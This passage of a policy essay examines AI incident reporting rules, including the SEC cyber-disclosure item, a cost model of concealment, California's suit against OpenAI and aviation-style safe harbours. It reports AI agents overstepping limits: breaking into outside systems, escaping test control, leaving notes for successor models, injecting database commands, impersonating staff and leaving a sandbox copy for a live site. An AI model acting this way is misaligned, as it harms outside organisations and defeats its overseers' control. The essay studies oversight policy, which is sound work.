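On 22 May 2025, the five financial groups petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, and they repeated the request in April 2026. Besides objecting to the definition of an incident and the delay exception, they argue that the item confuses companies, overwhelms investors with immaterial reports and gives criminals a means of extortion. They also say that it makes companies commit to a public account before they know the facts, and that shareholders may then sue over mistakes and insurers may use an early filing to refuse to pay.

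The complaint about confusion was fair in early 2024 but is weaker now, because companies have largely followed Gerding's advice and a much larger share of Item 1.05 filers report a material impact. The AT&T dispute shows that some confusion remains. Even on the highest count, companies across the whole stock market have disclosed only two or three incidents a month under Item 1.05, so the claim that they have "inundated" investors is not persuasive.

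The extortion argument is more serious. A gang that has broken into a company can threaten to tell the SEC that the company failed to report the breach. Pape notes that the petition cites a ransomware gang that did report its victim. This is probably AlphV's November 2023 complaint about MeridianLink, a lending software company. If so, the gang complained a month before the rule required companies to file, which suggests that attackers will use a disclosure rule as a threat even when they have misread it.

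Erez Liebermann, a partner at Debevoise and former SEC enforcement official, told Pape that attackers have mentioned the disclosure rules in negotiations. Like Peirce, he thinks a filing strengthens the attacker's position by showing how serious the damage is. Liebermann has an interest in the outcome, since he defends companies in such cases and his firm helped prepare a separate letter calling for repeal, but he is also one of the few people likely to have seen these negotiations.

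The threat is much weaker once the company has reported. If an AI law required a confidential notice within days, someone who had stolen a model's weights would have little to threaten the developer with, because the regulator would already know. The notice also would not reveal to the thief how seriously the developer took the theft. This argument against Item 1.05 is therefore mainly an argument for reporting to a regulator first and publishing later.

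The banks also fear that AI will make filings more dangerous. Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America told Pape that even a filing without technical details could prompt AI systems to scan the company for weaknesses. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported mandatory incident reporting, said it was "a stretch" to call the filings a roadmap for attackers, because companies don't have to disclose which flaw the intruders used.

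To support Dalton's side, Pape cites a Google report from January 2025 and a British government assessment from 2024, which found that AI had mostly helped attackers with familiar techniques. Those findings are now too old to be reassuring. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Dortch's scenario is technically plausible, although an attacker with agents like OpenAI's could scan every bank without waiting for one to file.

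Dalton's main argument for keeping the rule is that public and confidential reports serve different purposes. Security staff can use the technical details in a confidential report, while investors use public filings to judge how well a company manages its risks over time. Without the rule, he said, the frequency and severity of incidents would become "invisible to the public".

The banks reply that companies would still report material incidents under Item 8.01 and in their regular reports. But the companies that used Item 8.01 in 2024 did so while Item 1.05 was in force, and some may have filed because they expected to have to file under Item 1.05 soon. Nobody knows how many would file without that requirement. Before 2023, companies relied on general principles, and disclosure was uneven. This is a reason to doubt that voluntary AI reporting will continue at its present level once public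 attention fades.

If the SEC keeps the rule, the groups want it at least to confirm that a company's predictions about an incident's scope, impact and repair qualify for securities law's existing safe harbour for forward-looking statements. This seems reasonable. A developer that makes a good-faith but wrong estimate of how far an AI agent got into a network should have to correct the report, but should not face a penalty for the estimate.

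### The rule's status in December 2026

Item 1.05 is still in force. The SEC has a public file on the petition, *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*, but as of early December 2026 it had not proposed to repeal the item. *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, lists a proposal to "rationalize" corporate disclosure, with a target date of October 2026. LexBlog (2026) noted in July that the proposal could change Regulation S-K, which contains Item 106.

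In November, the SEC published a narrower proposal on executive pay, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), which would amend several parts of Regulation S-K but leave Item 106 unchanged. A broader proposal could follow, because Atkins is still looking for disclosures to cut and Peirce now belongs to the majority. Repeal would normally require a formal proposal, a public comment period and a final vote, so companies will probably have to comply well into 2027.

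Three commissioners' votes were enough to adopt Item 1.05, so three could also repeal it. If Congress wants AI developers to build lasting monitoring and reporting systems, it should put the basic duty in a statute and let an agency adjust the list of reportable events.

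## Why incidents go unreported and what changes that

A developer with a legal duty to report incidents can still fail to report one for any of four reasons. Its staff may not detect the incident, or they may see a warning sign and not investigate it. They may investigate and decide that the event falls below the reporting threshold. Or the company may know that it has to report the incident and not do so. These failures look the same to outsiders, but a remedy for one can make another worse.

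### Four failures that look alike

| Failure | What in the rules encourages it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not detecting | A deadline that starts at discovery, with no duty to monitor | The false police tip in Philadelphia, which Anthropic found after 72 days |
| Not investigating | A duty that begins only when the company reaches a conclusion, for instance that its model was deceptive | The alert of 27 June 2026 at OpenAI, after which testing went on |
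| Judging the event too minor | A high or vague threshold that the company applies itself | The break-in at Hugging Face, which California officials placed below their state's threshold |
| Concealing | A small penalty and a low chance of discovery | Uber's data breach of 2016 |

The Hugging Face case shows how much the third failure depends on the law's wording. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the EU act did require a report of the same event, though it may not require one for future incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers SB 53's narrower coverage a mistake.

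Uber deliberately concealed a breach. Hackers stole the records of 57 million riders and drivers, and the company paid them $100,000 to keep quiet, disguised the payment as a reward for finding a software bug, and told the public a year later. A jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation, and Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states. Nobody has shown that an AI developer did anything similar. The other three failures can happen without bad faith, so a law aimed only at deliberate concealment would not address them.

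### When silence is cheaper

Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer $50 million in lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. If the developer conceals the incident, it pays nothing unless someone finds out, in which case it pays the same $50 million plus a $1 million fine. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is above 50/51, or about 98%.

Two changes to the rules lower the chance of discovery, *p*, above which reporting costs a company less than concealment. If discovered concealment costs the company a further $50 million, reporting is cheaper when 50 is less than 101*p*, so the threshold is about 50%. If a safe harbour for prompt reports instead cuts the cost of reporting to $10 million, the threshold is about 20%.

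The company's third option is not to look for incidents. A developer that never reviews its logs cannot conceal an incident it doesn't know about, so it risks only the ordinary $50 million if an outsider discovers the incident. The last three columns of the table give the expected cost of each choice at a 30% chance of discovery.

| Rule | Reporting beats concealing if discovery is more likely than | Look and report | Look and conceal | Do not look |
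|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | 98% | $50 million | $15.3 million | $15 million |
| Fine and a further $50 million loss for concealment | 50% | $50 million | $30.3 million | $15 million |
| Fine and a safe harbour | 20% | $10 million | $15.3 million | $15 million |
| All of these | 10% | $10 million | $30.3 million | $15 million |

Raising the penalty for concealment doubles the expected cost of hiding an incident but leaves the expected cost of not looking for one unchanged. At a 30% chance of discovery, a company that followed these figures would respond to the bigger penalty by not looking. Only the safe harbour makes looking and reporting the cheapest choice, and then by only $5 million, before the cost of the search. Heavy penalties for concealment therefore need to be paired with a duty to monitor.

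No company calculates this so precisely, and the $50 million figure is invented. The model also leaves out non-legal reasons to look for incidents, such as preventing the same failure from happening again. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts in 2026 although no reporting law required it to. In the model, the ratio between the fine and the cost of reporting matters more than the size of either. Suppose a short confidential notice cost only $500,000, mostly in staff time, and a company caught not reporting would lose only that amount plus the fine. A $1 million fine would then make reporting worthwhile if the chance of discovery were above 33%.

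The $1 million is California's maximum for each violation of SB 53. A developer that hides ten incidents could face ten such fines, but it also avoids the cost of ten reports, so the percentages stay the same. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it. New York's penalties shrank too. The version its legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, while the law that takes effect in January allows $1 million and $3 million. In the example, a $30 million fine would make reporting cheaper than hiding an incident if the chance of discovery were above 63%. With a $3 million fine, the chance would have to be above 94%.

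European fines can be much larger. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum is $900 million, which lowers the break-even chance to about 5%. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and fines do not encourage companies to report incidents that the act does not cover.

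### Evidence from withheld cyberattacks

Concealed incidents are hard to study because successful concealment leaves no trace. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) partly avoids this problem by comparing attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld but outside sources later revealed. All of these attacks predate the SEC's cyber rule, so managers had general guidance on disclosure and a good deal of discretion.

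Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders revealed an attack that managers had withheld, but by only 0.7% after a disclosed attack. The declines should have been about equal if managers chose what to disclose without regard to severity, so Amir and colleagues inferred that managers disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones. They also estimated that managers disclose when investors already put the likelihood of an attack at around 40%, which fits the model's prediction that companies disclose once secrecy looks unlikely to last.

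The gap has other possible explanations. Outsiders probably find big attacks more easily than small ones, so the withheld attacks that came to light may be worse than those that never did. Investors may also have been punishing companies for the cover-up. If that explains even part of the gap, listed companies already face a loss for concealment far larger than California's fine, since 2.9% of a company worth $20 billion is $580 million. But a developer faces no such market reaction if it isn't publicly traded or if the incident stays secret.

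A later study by the same researchers (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2019) found significant insider trading before companies disclosed attacks, in cases where managers had withheld the news. Managers were less likely to trade on what they knew when state law clearly required a report than when disclosure depended more on their own discretion. This is evidence for setting the reporting threshold with a list of reportable events rather than a test of materiality, at least for the narrow purpose of stopping insiders from profiting.

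The cost of disclosure to a company is less certain. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that selling increases and share returns drop when a company first discloses a hack. The market reaction is short-lived, although the company's policies change for up to five years. A manager who fears a lasting collapse in the share price is therefore probably overestimating the cost of reporting. However, the study covers hacks by outsiders, and investors may react differently if the company's own product carried out the hack.

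### What AI developers have reported

Before the summer of 2026, outsiders had little information about how AI developers reported safety incidents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed developers' reporting practices in November 2025. It described an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but could not establish how the companies carried out the agreement or how often they used it. OpenAI told the institute that it had incident response programmes and was still improving its procedures for AI safety incidents.

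The agreement belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely notice of actionable information to "the right sets of actors". Sharing among member developers may spread technical lessons quickly, but it doesn't help an outside company whose servers an agent has entered unless a member decides that the company is one of the right actors.

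The break-in at Hugging Face prompted other developers to check for similar incidents, and they quickly found some that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed (Matias and Zhang, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, 2026). Meta and Anthropic both said that their systems had taken unsanctioned actions in cybersecurity tests (KQ2, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Several companies found such cases within weeks of searching, which suggests that the main failure was in detecting them. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already required reports.

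Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been too small to matter to anyone outside the company, and OpenAI may have been investigating others when it answered, so the gap of more than 53 is not necessarily a count of concealed incidents. The state says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, so outsiders cannot sort them among the four failures.

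### California's lawsuit and the price of candour

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It lists further targets of OpenAI's agents, including foreign government databases that hold health information. No court has ruled on these allegations.

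A lawyer advising another developer would notice that OpenAI itself supplied the figure of more than 80 losses of control, which then appeared in the complaint as a sign that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". Other states have used the company's statements in the same way. The Alabama Attorney General's subpoena (2026) defines the July intrusion partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) asks for all materials on any earlier unauthorised access by an OpenAI model, and on the notes that models had apparently left for their successors. By early October the inquiries had reached other developers. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions reports that a Federal Trade Commission probe of several of them was likely to escalate.

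Cybersecurity lawyers learned this lesson earlier. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to give plaintiffs its outside investigators' report. A company that expects such an order has a reason to ask its investigators to report by phone instead of in writing. Liability can therefore cause the second failure as well as the fourth. Staff may investigate less, or write less down, because a thorough analysis may be used as evidence in court.

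OpenAI could not have avoided the lawsuit by keeping quiet, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and the state faults OpenAI for saying too little. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a small amount of public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If anything, the case shows that a developer may be penalised for disclosing an incident and also for disclosing too little, and no rule specifies how much disclosure would count in its favour.

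The money at stake is hard to estimate. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. If a court treated each of the 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, the combined penalty would be $265,000, a trivial amount for a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can also count violations by the number of customers misled, which could make the total enormous. A company that cannot tell which method a court will use will probably plan for the larger figure.

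Immunity would remove the fear of reporting, but it could also protect negligence. If everything in the complaint is true and OpenAI had sent a prompt notice in July, a broad safe harbour would have shielded it from liability despite weeks of ignored warnings, and left Hugging Face to bear its own losses. In its comments on a proposed federal framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, is what would put force behind a developer's other obligations.

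*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sets out three approaches to harm by AI agents: ordinary liability, immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and transparency, and compensation without proof of fault. Under the third, a developer risks less by reporting an incident candidly, because victims who can claim compensation without showing what the engineers knew have much less use for the developer's report. But such a scheme would also weaken the incentive to be careful unless developers with worse records paid more into it.

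### What aviation's immunity buys

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration responded by inviting pilots to report such close calls. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, and in 1976 NASA, which could not punish them, took over collecting the reports.

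NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary and confidential. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots with a recent violation on record. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

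*AI incident reporting*, a review of regulation in several countries, presents the aviation system as a model. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* attributes that system's success to its independent custodian, waiver of penalties and removal of identities. SAFE, a draft proposal for reporting incidents caused by AI agents, appeared after the Hugging Face break-in. It asks a developer to notify the affected organisation immediately and exposed customers within 72 hours, submit a confidential report within four business days (the same period as in Item 1.05), and publish preliminary findings within 30 days. TinyFish notes that SAFE has no independent custodian or legal safe harbour, and predicts that companies will act in their own interest and withhold reports until someone offers them protection.

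The flow of reports from pilots is good evidence that people will describe their mistakes if it is safe to do so. It is weaker evidence that reporting has helped reduce accidents, which have become rarer for many reasons, including better aircraft and training. Researchers also cannot use the reports to calculate how often a problem occurs, since nobody knows what share of pilots send one in.

AI differs from aviation in two relevant ways. An aviation near-miss usually has no victim, so waiving the pilot's fine takes nothing from anyone, but an AI agent that breaks into a company's systems may cause that company real losses. It is also much easier to keep one pilot among hundreds of thousands anonymous than one of a handful of AI developers. The aviation model therefore suits near-misses far better than it suits incidents that harmed outsiders.

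GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. A pilot is the right scale, because nobody has tested how AI developers would respond. The safest version would borrow CIRCIA's protection, which covers the report but not the facts in it, so victims could still sue for their losses. The regulator would also waive its own fine for the reported failure. To qualify, a developer would have to meet these conditions:

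- It reported on time and told every affected party it could identify.
- It kept the logs and gave investigators access to them.
- It had not ignored an earlier warning of the same failure.
- It carried out the repairs it promised.

The condition about earlier warnings addresses most of the complaint about negligence. By the state's account, OpenAI would not have qualified in July but might have in May, when staff first saw agents leaving notes for one another. A report then would have been far more useful.

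Such a safe harbour may not cut the cost of reporting from $50 million to the $10 million assumed in the model. If $30 million of the original cost comes from customers who leave, protection in court cannot prevent that loss, but keeping the report confidential can, at least for a near-miss that no outsider knows about. When an incident has already harmed someone, neither measure will save very much, and lawmakers must rely more on making unreported incidents likely to be discovered.

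### Employees who speak up

Concealing an incident is riskier when employees might report it, even if the fine stays the same. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. The main protections now cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team qualifies, but an outside contractor or an engineer who maintains the test servers and notices strange traffic might not. According to CSIS, New York's law has no whistleblower protection.

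Employees also have to know that the protection exists. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, says the insiders it surveyed were consistently unaware of their rights and of their employers' own channels for raising concerns. The survey is unpublished and the group campaigns on the issue, so the finding needs confirmation. A regulator could easily check it by asking developers' staff the same questions.

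Protection from dismissal may not be enough for people who stand to lose a great deal. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million. A similar programme would be almost useless under SB 53, which caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million. A single violation could never pass the SEC's threshold, and even without the threshold, the largest award would be $300,000. The AI Whistleblower Initiative notes that employees of frontier developers often earn in the middle to high six figures, so few of them would risk a career for an award worth less than a year's pay.

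It may be better to copy another part of the aviation system, which lets pilots file reports without asking the airline. An AI regulator could accept confidential reports directly from engineers and protect those who admit their own mistakes. An engineer who dismissed an alert usually knows more about it than the executive who would sign the company's report. Direct reporting would also bring in incidents that nobody with the authority to conceal them was ever told about.

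### Audits, records and other people's reports

GovAI's remaining recommendations deal mostly with detection and investigation. It would extend mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, giving developers less room to decide that an event does not count. It wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve and to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

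It also calls for more reliable agent attribution, meaning ways to tell whose agent did something. A company that finds an intruder in its logs may see only a rented server's address, so it doesn't know which developer to complain to. Better attribution would make every kind of incident that affects an outsider more likely to be discovered. It would also let developers who were not responsible rule themselves out.

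The case for audits is strong in principle, but there is little evidence for it because few outside auditors have examined a frontier developer's incident records. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, counts independent audits among the bill's core parts, along with incident reporting and an emergency power for the government. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that a private auditing industry is the best choice when only about five companies need assessing, and suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent. Private auditors also depend on their clients for future work. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of a paper led by the law professor Noam Kolt, argues that reports to government, industry and civil society would give each of them a clearer view of new risks, but this holds only if someone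 can check that the reports are true.

Retaining logs raises the chance that an incident is eventually discovered, even if no auditor reads the logs at the time. Every row of the model depends on that chance. A developer that deletes its records after 30 days can truthfully say in September that it has no evidence of an incident in July. If it must keep them for years, a later search, a lawsuit or a new employee can still reveal the incident.

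When an incident reaches outsiders, reports by other people may be the most effective remedy. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that did not exist, tried to slip commands into its database, and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one.

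Both organisations published accounts on the same day, although no regulator required either to do so. Trajectory's account included an embarrassing gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Neely thinks both were candid because each was certain the other would publish. In the model, too, a company gains nothing by concealing an incident when discovery is certain, even if the fine is tiny. However, both were small organisations with reputations for openness to protect, so a large developer facing lawsuits might behave differently. There is also no other party to publish an account when an AI model deceives its testers or tampers with its monitor inside the developer's own systems.

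Some incidents have no responsible developer to report them. Matias and Zhang cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June 2026 that freely available AI models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that copies itself from device to device and adapts as it spreads. The people who run such models will not report themselves. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends that governments support independent incident databases and check industry reports against them. Governments cannot use a database to confirm that a developer reported everything, but one well-documented case missing from the official file is enough to start an inquiry.

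Another obstacle to reporting is that a company that discloses alone looks worse than its silent rivals. A legal duty on every large developer may help with this. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Concern about disclosing alone could partly explain the request. A less flattering explanation is that several states were investigating the company at the time.

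### Who will read the reports

Stronger incentives to report can produce too many reports. US banks must report suspicious transactions and risk heavy fines if they miss one, but they face no penalty for reporting too many. They now file more than four million reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up. An AI law with large penalties and a vague reporting threshold would also push developers to report too much, though there are fewer developers than banks.

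For a rough estimate of the regulator's workload, suppose that five developers each report 80 incidents a year (OpenAI's figure, treated as if it covered a single year). The regulator would receive 400 reports a year, or about eight a week. If each took an analyst two days, four analysts could handle them. If near-misses were ten times as common and took as long to read, the office would need nearly 40 more people, who would have to understand AI agents well enough to recognize which reports mattered. Developers compete for the same people and pay much more.

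Most near-miss reports should take only minutes to read. The regulator could ask for a few lines and a choice from fixed categories, sort the reports by which safeguard failed, and request a full account only when the same safeguard kept failing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats which fields to make mandatory as unsettled. It notes that some details, such as the number of users harmed, may be hard to assess at first and could be reported later. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* includes how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

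Penalties can discourage developers from flooding a regulator with trivial reports if they target that behavior. A regulator shouldn't fine a developer for an honest report that turns out to be trivial, because that would make developers afraid to report again. It could fine one that hid a serious incident among hundreds of minor ones or left out facts it clearly had. Developers that repeatedly sent useless notices could lose the right to use the short form.

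Reporters also need to see that someone acts on their reports. NASA publishes alerts and a monthly bulletin based on pilots' reports, so a pilot can find out, for example, that a confusing runway sign was removed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses national arrangements, including whether officials have published any record since 2024 of receiving, handling or reporting specific AI incidents, and whether the rules explicitly cover near-misses. California's first summary, due in 2027, will be anonymised. If it contains only totals, a developer's staff will not be able to tell whether anyone read their report.
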